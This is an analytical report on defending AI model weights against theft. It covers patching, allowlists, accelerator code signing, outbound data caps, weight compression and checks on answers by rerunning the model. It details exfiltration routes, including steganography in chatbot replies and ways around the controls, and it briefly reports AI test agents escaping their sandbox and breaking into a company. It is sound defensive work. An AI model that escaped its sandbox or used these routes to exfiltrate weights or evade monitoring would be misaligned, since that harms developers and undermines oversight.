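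These were Anthropic's claims about its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. In one exercise, an attacker had to complete 32 steps, from first exploring a simulated company network to taking it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is better evidence about unattended systems than about a well-monitored datacentre. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models accidentally broke into a real company, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in July.

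The argument that defenders gain begins with their head start. A maker has the source code and can search it for flaws before anyone else sees the product, and each flaw it fixes is gone for every customer who updates. An August 2026 open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations, described in Insurance Journal, calls this period "the defenders' window". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) predicts that AI will favour defence through faster patching and better detection. It also argues against reserving the strongest models for a few approved partners, on the grounds that attackers won't wait and can already do harm with weaker ones. Both documents come from companies that sell these models.

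Attackers can find and exploit a flaw with hours of computing, while defenders must also write a fix, test it, distribute it and restart machines. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. Every released patch also shows attackers what was wrong, and they can work this out faster with a model that compares the old and new versions.

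*Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, argues that human reviewers already receive more reports of software flaws than they can handle, and that some programmes for receiving these reports have closed, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. The number of catalogued flaws was 62 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report, as cited in Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026).

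The statistics don't yet show how much AI has contributed to the rise in exploited flaws. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) links the rise to AI, but acknowledges that its 2025 data predate the latest models. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed the patching backlog more than AI. CrowdStrike says exploitation was already speeding up before frontier models arrived, though it expects the models to speed it up further.

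Whether faster discovery of flaws helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on whether fixes are also installed faster. If the number of listed flaws doubled and the repair time stayed at 43 days, the median organisation would have about four open on an average day instead of two. A developer that writes its own access proxy could use AI to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix the same day. BMC firmware takes longer to fix because operators must wait for the server maker to pass on each fix, so attackers probably gain more than defenders there, at least for the next few years.

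### Intruders who remain after the patch

CitrixBleed (CVE-2023-4966) was a flaw in NetScaler, Citrix's line of gateways and load balancers. It let an attacker without login credentials read parts of a device's memory, which often contained the tokens that keep users logged in.

Citrix released a patch on 10 October 2023. Mandiant then found that attackers had been using the flaw since late August, about six weeks before the patch. It also found that attackers had used stolen sessions to get in after victims had installed the patch. The patched software no longer leaked memory, but it still accepted tokens that had already leaked, so operators also had to end every open session and make everyone log in again. Criminals from the ransomware group LockBit used the flaw to break into a Boeing parts business.

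Tokens bound to the user's device would have been useless to these thieves. On 10 July 2025, CISA listed another memory-reading flaw in the same products, CVE-2025-5777 (notice reposted on Cal Poly's *Feed aggregator*, 2025).

The same problem appeared in Ivanti VPN gateways in the autumn of 2026. Attackers combined three zero-days to get into the devices, then stole credentials and looked for Windows administrator passwords and the recovery keys for encrypted disks. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that their activity evaded Ivanti's integrity checker, so a compromised device could still pass the check. The security company Rapid7 advised customers to look for signs of compromise after patching and, where possible, to save memory and logs before any restart. In a more extreme case, the intruders in Cisco's ASA firewalls kept their access through upgrades.

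CISA has built this into its new directive. In its announcement, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*, CISA warns that a patch "generally does not evict a threat actor". Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable for the most urgent cases, counted from the moment CISA lists a flaw. Agencies should decide within 2 hours whether they are affected, collect evidence and patch within 24 hours, analyse the evidence between 24 and 48 hours, and report by 72 hours. A developer following this timetable could still lose its weights on the first day, but it would probably find out within the week instead of months later.

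### A fix that was incomplete

Even an operator who installs every patch promptly depends on the maker fixing the flaw properly. In January 2025 the server maker Supermicro released a fix for a BMC firmware flaw that NVIDIA's security team had reported. The BMC was supposed to accept only updates signed by Supermicro. But each update file contained a table listing the parts to check, and an attacker could alter the table so that the BMC checked the original code but installed something else.

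Supermicro's fix restricted what the table could contain. Binarly, a firmware security company, found a way round those restrictions (CVE-2025-7937) and a related flaw (CVE-2025-6198) that defeated the hardware check meant to catch tampered firmware at start-up. Both became public in September 2025, about eight months after the original fix, and until then an operator with the latest firmware would have believed the problem was solved.

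Either flaw would have let an intruder who already had administrator access to the BMC install firmware that survived a reinstall of the operating system. Because both flaws required that access, neither gave an attacker a way into the datacentre. A patched version number shows only that the operator installed the fix. Testing whether the fix works means trying to break it, which few customers can do for firmware whose code they cannot see.

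### The cost of restarting a cluster

Operators have a financial reason to postpone updates. A large training job spreads its calculations over thousands of accelerators that work in step, so removing one server can stop all of them. The job then has to reload its last saved state and repeat the work it had done since.

If a cluster had 16,000 accelerators, each worth $3 an hour, stopping it for four hours to update firmware would waste $192,000 of computing time. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, and small beside the value of the weights. Stopping once a month during a four-month training run would cost about 1 per cent of that $78 million.

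Training jobs stop often anyway. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about that size. Of these, 47 were planned, some for firmware upgrades, and 419, nearly eight a day, were unexpected. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

An operator can use those unexpected stops to patch servers in batches. Suppose the cluster has 2,000 servers and 40 patched spares. At each stop, staff replace 40 unpatched servers with the spares, then patch the removed servers for the next swap. Fifty swaps would cover the whole cluster in about six and a half days with little extra lost time. That would meet CISA's 14-day deadline but not its 3-day one, so an urgent flaw would still justify stopping everything at once.

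Serving clusters are easier to patch because the operator can restart one group of accelerators while the others answer customers. Vendors can help by releasing small fixes separately from large upgrades. In October 2026, Cisco let customers fix a flaw in its email gateway by updating one component instead of the whole system. Operators can therefore reasonably schedule updates to limit downtime, but downtime is a poor reason to go weeks without patching servers that can read model weights.

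### Is a fully patched datacentre a safe one?

The argument that it is has four premises:

1. A thief must exploit a software flaw to steal the weights.
2. The maker knows about every such flaw and has released a fix that works.
3. The operator has installed the fix on every affected machine.
4. Nobody broke in before the operator installed it.

If all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow for theft over the network. The first is false as a general rule, because Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key, other intruders use stolen passwords, and an employee may already have access. The second fails for zero-days, bad fixes like Supermicro's, and devices that no longer receive updates. The third is achievable, but organisations rarely manage it, according to Verizon's figures, and an owner can't patch a device it has forgotten about. CitrixBleed and the Ivanti attacks are exceptions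 to the fourth.

Whether the argument holds depends on the attacker. It is nearly right for RAND's OC1 (amateurs and hackers who attack at random), because most of them rely on public exploit code for flaws that already have fixes. It also holds for many OC2 attackers, professionals who scan widely and move on when a target is up to date, though some will try stolen passwords instead. It fails for the disgruntled employees in OC3, who don't need a software flaw, and for any crime syndicate that can buy a zero-day.

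The argument does not hold against OC4 and OC5, the state agencies. They can find or buy zero-days, and in the ASA campaign one such attacker operated on devices whose firmware was fully up to date. Patching is still worth doing against them because it forces them to use a zero-day, which they might lose if somebody discovers the attack. But a developer that expects these attackers has to assume that an intruder already controls some machine inside its network, and set up its other defences so that this machine cannot run the intruder's tools or send the weights out.

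## Allowlisting: permitting only what is listed

To steal weights, an intruder who controls one machine inside the network usually also needs tools to run and somewhere outside to send the data. An allowlist permits only what is on it, so it can deny both, even if nobody has seen the tools or the destination before. A blocklist refuses what is on it and permits everything else, as antivirus software does with its catalogue of known malware.

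No blocklist could have covered LINE VIPER, the malware on Cisco firewalls, because each victim's copy was different. To write an allowlist, a company only has to know which software it uses.

A missing entry in an allowlist comes to light quickly because it stops somebody's work and they complain, whereas an attack that gets through a gap in a blocklist may go unnoticed. But the usual correction is to add an entry, so allowlists tend to grow.

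### Network destinations

A destination allowlist limits which machines a server may contact. In its strict form, which engineers call deny-by-default egress, the server can open an outbound connection only if a rule permits it.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in restricted environments, uses an allowlist. According to NVIDIA, a proxy intercepts every connection the agent tries to open and checks the destination, the port (a number that identifies a service on the destination machine) and the program making the request. If no rule matches, the proxy blocks the connection, even when the agent is trying to reach another AI model.

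A rule can identify a destination by its numeric address or by its name. A firewall can check an address quickly, but cloud services change their addresses often, and thousands of unrelated sites may share one address. A name is more specific, but the proxy has to look up the address itself. Otherwise, a program could give a listed name and connect somewhere else.

Destination lists normally cover only connections that start inside the network. A chatbot's answer travels back over a connection that the customer opened, and the developer cannot list every customer in advance. If a thief with access to a serving machine sent out weights disguised as answers, a destination list would not stop the theft, and the developer would have to rely on limits on the volume of outgoing data.

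### Programs

A program allowlist controls what may run on a laptop or server. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) compares the ways a computer can recognise a listed program. "Whitelisting" is the older term for the same technique.

The two strongest methods are hashes and digital signatures, which both use cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's entire contents, so changing one character produces a different hash. A computer can check a file's digital signature, as a BMC does before it installs signed firmware.

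| What the list checks | Main weakness | When staff must update the list |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Any file an intruder can put there will run | Rarely |
| File name | Malware can have the same name | Rarely |
| File size | An attacker can make malware the same size | When a new version has a different size |
| Publisher's signature | Accepts everything from that publisher, including old versions with known flaws | When a publisher is new or changes its key |
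| Hash | Blocks legitimate software after every update until staff add the new hash | At every update |

Sedgewick and colleagues consider combining signature and hash checks the most accurate method, though it takes the most upkeep. Checking the folder alone is reasonable only if strict controls prevent everyone but authorised administrators from changing its contents.

The SD-WAN attackers probably installed an outdated version of the controller software. Cisco had signed that version, so an allowlist that checked only the publisher would have accepted it. An allowlist of hashes would have blocked it, provided that someone had removed the old version's hash.

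The guide recommends building the list from a freshly installed machine, since any malware already on an older one could end up on the list. The company should then test the list in audit mode, in which the computer records unlisted programs but still runs them. Only enforcement mode blocks unlisted programs, so a company that says it has allowlisting on its servers should also say which mode the servers use.

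Some products ask the user whether to run an unlisted program. Anthropic reports that users of its AI agents approved roughly 93 per cent of similar permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure is not an error rate. But a user who approves nearly every request is a poor safeguard against the rare malicious one.

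### Code on the accelerators

An accelerator can also reject unapproved code. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for chips inside a weight enclave. Each accelerator would check a signature on everything it runs, down to individual operations such as matrix multiplication. The document is a preliminary draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level, and security staff from AI developers contributed to it.

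The accelerator has to make this check itself because an intruder may control its host. Someone with administrator rights on the host may be able to switch off the host's program allowlist, but could not make the accelerator run unsigned code.

Current chips do not fully provide this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected zone in the server's main processor. They urge developers to press chip makers for these features early in a new chip's design, since hardware security takes years to develop.

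### What allowlists stop

Allowlists are most useful against attacks that no patch can stop yet. For example, attackers with a zero-day in a VPN gateway often need to install a program on a machine behind it, or connect that machine to a server they have rented. Allowlists on the internal machines can block both steps before the gateway is patched, even if the defenders don't know what the flaw is.

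At Fireworks AI, the intruder ran an unauthorised program on development machines. An enforced program allowlist could have blocked it, unless the program was a script run by software already on the list. A destination allowlist would obstruct a thief who had reached the weights and tried to send a terabyte to an address not on the list.

Program allowlists also keep staff from installing software carelessly. An engineer may download a convenient tool that contains a serious flaw, and the security team won't patch it because they don't know it is there. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that most allowlisting products can keep an inventory of the software and versions on every machine. This would help staff find the last unpatched copies of a program.

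### Attacks that use what the list permits

Allowlisting doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in an approved program. A buffer overflow like the one in the ASA campaign lets the attacker's instructions run inside that program. The intruders then loaded LINE VIPER directly into memory, so allowlisting based on files would have missed that too. Most allowlisting products check only files in storage, according to Sedgewick and colleagues. Patches and memory protections are the remedies for buffer overflows.

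A permitted network service can itself have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their restricted environment through a flaw in the only network service they were permitted to use. GitLab (2026), which makes software-development tools, concluded that operators need to write allowlists more carefully to minimise what an agent can reach.

Attackers can also use a permitted site as a relay. In 2015 the security company FireEye described HAMMERTOSS, malware it linked to a group that it suspected of working for the Russian government. The malware looked for instructions on Twitter and GitHub and uploaded stolen data to commercial cloud storage. A company that permitted those sites for ordinary work would also have let the malware's traffic through. For an AI developer, the greater danger is a rule that permits an entire cloud storage service, because a thief can open an account there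 too. The remedy is to permit only the developer's own account.

An interpreter is a program that runs instructions from a text file or the keyboard. Once an interpreter is on the allowlist, an intruder may be able to run any script through it. CrowdStrike reported in 2016 that a Russian group inside the US Democratic National Committee's network had used a backdoor written for PowerShell, an interpreter Microsoft supplies with Windows. Some allowlisting products can approve individual scripts, while others can only permit or block a whole scripting language. An AI developer can't block Python, the main language of AI research, so the developer has to approve scripts individually or keep the interpreter away from the weights.

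Compromised updates from trusted suppliers are harder to guard against. SolarWinds makes network-monitoring software called Orion. Intruders got into the system that produced Orion's updates and added a backdoor before SolarWinds signed the finished files. Up to 18,000 customers had installed a compromised update by the time FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

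An allowlist based on publisher would have accepted the update because the signature was genuine. An allowlist based on hashes would probably have accepted it too, since administrators usually verify an update's signature and then add its hash. A few days of testing might not have exposed the backdoor, which could stay inactive for up to two weeks.

Many products let administrators name trusted updaters, whose files join the list automatically. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that if an attacker compromises one of these updaters, every machine that relies on the list may be at risk. Without trusted updaters, however, the list may block legitimate patches and leave known flaws unpatched for longer. The guide also describes a middle option, in which the company adds its own signature to the publisher's. Staff can then refuse an update, but in the SolarWinds case they would have had to find the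 backdoor to know that they should.

A destination allowlist would have helped more, because the backdoor had to contact an outside server for instructions. In 2021 CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outbound connections from the Orion server would have neutralised the malware, and that it had seen this work for some victims. A developer should therefore restrict outbound connections even from servers that run only signed software from reputable companies.

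### When approved operations combine to leak data

Even if every operation on an accelerator is signed, someone could combine individually authorised operations to carry data out, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. Suppose one operation copies a block of numbers within the accelerator's memory, and another returns the contents of an output area to the host. A model may need both to answer a question. If an intruder on the host could run them in an order that no engineer intended, they might return weights instead of an answer, and every signature would still be valid.

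Engineers cannot test every sequence of approved operations. With 50 operations, there are 50¹⁰, or nearly 10¹⁷, possible sequences of ten, and a real workload has far more than ten steps.

One of the two remedies the draft standard suggests is task sequence verification, in which the accelerator's firmware accepts operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, demonstrates a related method that does not require trusting the server's main processor. An AI developer would probably need the chip maker's help to build this in.

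The other remedy uses fused kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator, and a fused kernel combines several operations into one, so the host can't call the steps separately. If three fused kernels replaced the 50 operations, there would be only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to run ten in a row, few enough for a computer to go through them all. Engineers would still have to verify that the kernels leak nothing, alone or together. A developer could switch to fused kernels without the chip maker's help, though the software may become more complicated.

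Both remedies look easiest to apply when serving a finished model, because the chips repeat much the same calculations for every token. In fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings, the calculations vary more between experiments. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both remedies as an open question for all these uses, including serving. Until someone answers it, a signature check on accelerators will stop an intruder's own code but not the misuse of approved code.

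### What Anthropic and OpenAI have announced

In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said that its program allowlist and monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware" on company devices. This modest claim is realistic, since a capable attacker can work through permitted programs. Anthropic also required cryptographic signatures on code changes in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, and it planned to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. The report describes limits on the volume of outbound traffic but no list of permitted destinations.

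OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research environment that blocks outbound connections by default and permits only specific internet destinations. Private links to cloud services keep the list short, because that traffic doesn't need a route to the internet. The post also calls exceptions "vital" in some cases, provided other controls compensate for them.

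After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI reported that it was narrowing or removing outbound access across its research clusters. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the restrictions, and other controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. High-risk workloads have no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies cached material for particular tasks.

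The 2024 post presented private network links as a way to reduce exposure, but the 2026 report includes them among the alternative paths that OpenAI now has to limit. The number of entries on an allowlist can therefore be misleading. If a permitted service can connect to a hundred others, an intruder who takes control of it may be able to reach them all.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic, too, had failures along permitted paths, which led it to revise the restrictions on its AI agents. Those restrictions apply to customer products, so the failures are weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's weight storage. Outsiders can't judge how strict either company's lists are, because neither account gives their length or the number of exceptions.

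### The cost to researchers who change code daily

Allowlists work best on machines that rarely change. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Guidelines for Application Whitelisting in Industrial Control Systems* calls database servers and operators' control screens ideal candidates for this reason. The machines that serve a finished AI model are similar, since they may run the same software for weeks. Allowlists are less suited to research clusters, which run new code every day.

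Suppose 200 researchers each want to run five new versions of their code a day, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each one. The 1,000 reviews would take about 167 hours, or a working day for 21 people, and the researchers would lose time waiting. Having a computer sign every version automatically would remove the delay, but no one would check the code, and the signature would show only whose account submitted it.

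AI can do some of this work. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to deceive an AI reviewer. A human should still approve any change that affects access to the weights.

The SL5 draft deals with the burden of allowlisting by setting stricter rules inside weight enclaves than elsewhere on the isolated network. Inside an enclave, only tested and signed code may run, and researchers may not use interactive coding environments, which run each line as soon as it is typed. Elsewhere, researchers can run code that has not passed full human review, including experiments that AI models write, in confined environments with limited privileges.

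This is a sensible compromise because most daily changes can then happen away from the weights. It is much harder on researchers who study a model's internal workings, since they often need both direct access to the weights and the freedom to try things quickly. A developer could give them tested tools, but they would have to wait for anything new.

Moving to stricter rules is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research environments caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and that many workloads were still on hold until they met the new requirements. The work included stronger isolation and continuous security testing as well as network restrictions, so the cost can't be attributed to allowlisting alone. Still, it suggests that building a research cluster around strict lists costs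 less than imposing them later.

Delays like these create pressure for exceptions. A team with a deadline asks for access to one more site, and the request is usually reasonable. If a company grants two permanent exceptions a week, it will have 104 after a year. If exceptions instead expire after 90 days unless renewed, the number levels off at about 26, plus any that are renewed.

### What makes a list strong

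A strong allowlist is short, because an attacker can try to misuse any entry on it. When counting entries, the operator should also count everything that the permitted services can reach.

Allowlist entries are specific. A rule might permit one version of a program to contact one storage account on one port, whereas a looser rule would let any program contact the whole storage service. Specific rules need more upkeep, which is a good reason to apply them first to the few machines that can read the model weights.

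Signatures should protect the list as well as the programs on it. Otherwise an intruder could add an entry without defeating any of the checks. Two people should approve each change, and each entry should have an owner and an expiry date. Reviewers need few enough requests to read them properly, because people readily approve prompts when there are many.

Finally, something outside the protected server should enforce the list, because an intruder with administrator rights on the server may be able to switch off an enforcement program running there. Such a program is still useful because it can identify which program is requesting a connection, which a separate firewall usually can't. OpenAI's plan for high-risk workloads uses two separate layers, one around the individual workload and one in the wider cluster. The inner layer can apply detailed rules, and an intruder who disables it still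 has to get past the outer one. The accounts that control the outer layer's rules must be unusable from the server, or the intruder could change those rules.

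## Caps on outbound data

An egress cap limits how much data may leave a network in a given time, for example to one megabit per second or ten gigabytes a day. An intruder who has reached the weights can still send them out, but more slowly.

Monitoring covers the same traffic as a cap, but it works only if a person or a program notices the theft. A server that sends a hundred times its usual volume will probably set off an alarm, so a careful thief sends the file slowly or makes it look like ordinary traffic. A cap applies to all outbound data, so it limits how much a thief can send even if nobody can tell the stolen data from legitimate traffic.

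A cap without monitoring only delays the loss, since a patient thief will eventually have the whole file. The two work much better together because a slower theft gives monitoring more time to detect it. If monitoring has a 1 per cent chance of catching a theft each day, a two-hour theft will almost certainly succeed, while a 93-day theft has only a 39 per cent chance of going unnoticed.

### The argument from size

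The argument for capping an AI datacentre's outbound data is short:

1. Model weights are very large.
2. The data that the datacentre has to send out is much smaller.
3. A cap can therefore let the legitimate data through and still make a theft of the weights take too long.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the cap covers every way out and the intruder can't raise it. A cap on the main network doesn't limit weights that leave through the management network or on a disk that someone carries out.

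The time a theft takes follows from a simple formula:

time = size ÷ compression factor ÷ rate the thief can use

For a model of 1 TB, some illustrative rates give these times:

| Rate the thief can use | Uncompressed | Compressed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
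| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

How long a cap needs to delay a theft depends on how quickly the defenders react and how quickly the model loses its value. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes thefts by speed. The fastest are over before anyone can intervene. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the company's response team a chance to stop it, and one that takes months or years may leave the thief with a model no longer worth having.

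Even a cap that makes the transfer take 93 days may not be enough against a state. The median espionage intruder in Mandiant's cases stayed undetected for 122 days, about a month longer than the transfer would take. A developer that expects such intruders needs either a cap low enough that the theft would take years, or much faster detection than those victims had.

### When the output is large too

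The second premise is weakest for a popular chatbot. Suppose a service sends a million tokens a second at four bytes each. Its cap has to allow at least 4 megabytes per second, and a thief who took over the whole channel could send 1 TB in about 2.9 days.

That volume is realistic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, including the space, that is 600 GB a day, which would reach the size of a 1 TB model in less than two days.

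A thief could not use the whole channel in practice, because customers would complain about receiving nonsense instead of answers. The thief has to hide the weights in a fraction of the traffic, and the size of that fraction matters as much as the cap.

A developer can also cap each part of the service separately. If 1,000 groups of accelerators share the work equally, each group sends 1,000 tokens, or 4 kilobytes, a second. If every group is capped at that rate, a thief who controlled only one would need nearly eight years to send 1 TB. To go faster, the thief would have to control more groups and send a different part of the file from each. Separate caps therefore protect well against an intruder on one server, but much less well against an intruder who controls the system that installs software on all the servers.

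The caps would have to be higher than these averages to allow for the busiest hour of the day. A thief could use the spare capacity at night.

### How small a thief can make the weights

A company that stores each weight in fewer bits still needs the model to answer customers quickly, so it cannot use a format that is slow to unpack. A thief could use such a format and spend weeks restoring the file after it arrives.

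*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a thief gains from this freedom. Its method divides each layer's weights into small groups and builds a codebook of typical groups. For each real group, it stores only the number of the closest codebook entry. It then does the same with the differences between the real weights and the codebook entries, up to four times. The thief sends the codebooks and entry numbers, rebuilds an approximate model from them, and trains it briefly to repair the damage from compression.

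The experiments used two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, both originally stored at 16 bits per weight. The main test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Score with a leading conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
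| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

On the smaller model, the method reduced the file to about a fourteenth of its size and lowered the score by only 1.6 points. The repair training used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the amount used in the model's original training. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same repair training, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

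Brown and colleagues claim that attackers could compress models 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but these results support only the bottom of that range. The larger model lost 22 points at about an eleventh of its original size, though it had only a twentieth as much repair training. At 1.15 bits, even the smaller model gave the correct next token in ordinary web text about a third less probability on average.

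The evidence for higher compression ratios comes from Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta. Its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold compression, but nobody tested whether the restored model could still answer questions. The result suggests that large models are easier to compress, which would make frontier models easier to steal. It doesn't show that a thief could shrink one a hundredfold and still have a useful model.

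These ratios also start from 16 bits per weight. A trillion-parameter model that takes up 1 TB already uses only 8 bits per weight, so at 1.15 bits it would shrink about sevenfold, to 144 GB. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need 13 days to send it instead of 93. When choosing a cap, a developer should use the compressed size and assume that compression will improve.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

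Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the thief could only get the weights out through a chatbot's answers. In their scenario, an intruder who controls the server uses steganography to hide the data in ordinary-looking replies, for example by choosing between synonyms according to a code. Accomplices with fake accounts ask harmless questions and extract the hidden data from the replies.

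Their target resembles GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. The service has 100 million daily users, of whom up to 200,000 are fake, and a tenth of the bits in each reply can carry stolen data. They assumed that the thief could compress the weights 32 times. Putting the upper end of these estimates into their formula gives the following times:

| What the average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
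|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, stealing the uncompressed weights through text would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of success. Compressing them by a factor of 32 would raise that to 83 per cent, but would leave only half a bit per weight. The smaller test model lost eight points on MMLU at close to that level of compression.

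Several of the assumptions favour the thief. Two hundred thousand fake accounts that each receive ten pages a day would be hard to run without attracting attention, and with 2,000 accounts, every theft in the table would take a hundred times longer. The model also leaves out the chance that someone notices the thief compressing terabytes of weights on a company server. On the other hand, it assumes that outbound capacity matches what users need and that a filter blocks anything that doesn't look like an answer, and without those controls the thief could send the weights file directly.

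The same study tested three defences that change the weights. In the first, the developer trains the model so that its weights are less alike, which makes them harder for a thief to compress. This increased the difficulty by only 3 to 10 per cent, which is too little to matter.

The second defence, proposed by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, changes the weights every few minutes without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times should not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could largely undo the changes with standard mathematics by first converting every piece to a common form. They restored a single layer easily, but trying to restore a whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still make the theft harder.

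They preferred the third, a forensic watermark for tracing stolen copies. It marks the weights of each server's copy with a hidden 128-bit record of the time and place. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second per layer, and the mark survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark doesn't slow a theft, and it is useless if an intelligence agency runs the stolen copy in secret and the developer never gets to examine it.

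### Images, speech and video

The most serious objection to egress caps is that a cap suited to a text service is far too low for one that sends pictures or speech, while a cap high enough for video would let an attacker steal the weights within hours, as shown in the table of theft times.

Brown and colleagues reply that the server with the language model can send a short written description to a separate image server, which draws the picture and delivers it to the customer. The link between the two servers then carries only text, so the developer can cap it as if the service offered only text.

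If a separate program turns a language model's text into speech, the model's server needs to send only the text, which is about a thousandth the size of the audio. Thirty minutes of audio at a common quality takes up about 29 megabytes, while the words spoken in that time, perhaps 4,500 of them, take up about 27 kilobytes.

The reply works only if the developer is willing to protect the image and speech programs' weights less well, because those weights stay behind the looser cap. It does not work for a single model that produces text, pictures and sound from the same weights, because there is nowhere to put the narrow link. A developer that wants a low cap may have to give up such a design for its most capable model, or use that model only for text.

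### Checking answers by running the model again

A cap treats all outbound data alike, and a thief can use whatever capacity it allows. Rinberg and colleagues propose making most of that capacity useless for theft by checking that an answer is the one the model should have given.

A program picks each token from the model's probabilities using a random number. The random numbers all derive from a starting value called a seed. Someone who reruns the model with the same question and seed should therefore get the same answer. If a compromised server has altered the wording to hide data, its answer will differ from the rerun.

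Two untampered runs can also differ slightly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. In the tests, rounding could change the choice at only about 2 per cent of tokens. The checking server scores each token by how plausibly rounding alone could explain it. A token passes if it was nearly tied with another likely token, but counts as suspicious if the model would hardly ever have picked it.

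Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the checking server already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens in one pass instead of producing them one at a time. This typically gives 3 to 10 times the throughput. The server also needs to check only a random sample of messages. If 1 per cent of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

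A thief must then either send hidden data quickly and be flagged, or use only the near ties. On the largest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the near ties could carry less than 0.5 per cent of the data that unchecked answers could. A theft that would otherwise take one day would therefore take more than 200 days.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the limit of 200 from 500 ordinary prompts with answers of up to 500 tokens, and nobody staged a theft to test it. They assumed that every acceptable alternative can carry data, which favours the thief. But a real thief would choose the prompts, perhaps looking for ones that produce many near ties, and the study does not show how much that would help. Commercial services may also have more near ties than laboratory machines. When the team sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5 per cent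 of the points where they could have, against 0.2 per cent for a Llama model on the team's own machine.

The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. The paper gives it as below 1 in 100 tokens in one place and as 1 in 10,000 in another. If a service sends a million tokens a second and every token is checked, the first rate means up to 10,000 false alarms a second and the second means 100. Staff couldn't investigate each one at either rate, so they would have to look for accounts or servers with unusually many.

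The method also depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

| The method assumes that | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| The checking server is honest | An intruder who controls it can approve every answer |
| A tamper-proof log records each question, answer and seed | The compromised server can log an honest answer and send a different one |
| Nobody can predict which answers the server will check | The thief hides data only in the others |
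| The thief can't choose the seeds | The thief can try seeds until an honest answer happens to carry the right data |
| Nothing leaks through side channels, such as the timing of messages | The thief can send data as a pattern of delays |

The checking server is easier to protect than the servers that answer customers. It doesn't have to be fast, so it can run simple code on isolated hardware, and it needs to send out little more than its verdicts. The assumption about seeds may be harder to meet, because some services let customers set the seed to get repeatable answers. A developer that wants this protection should withdraw that option.

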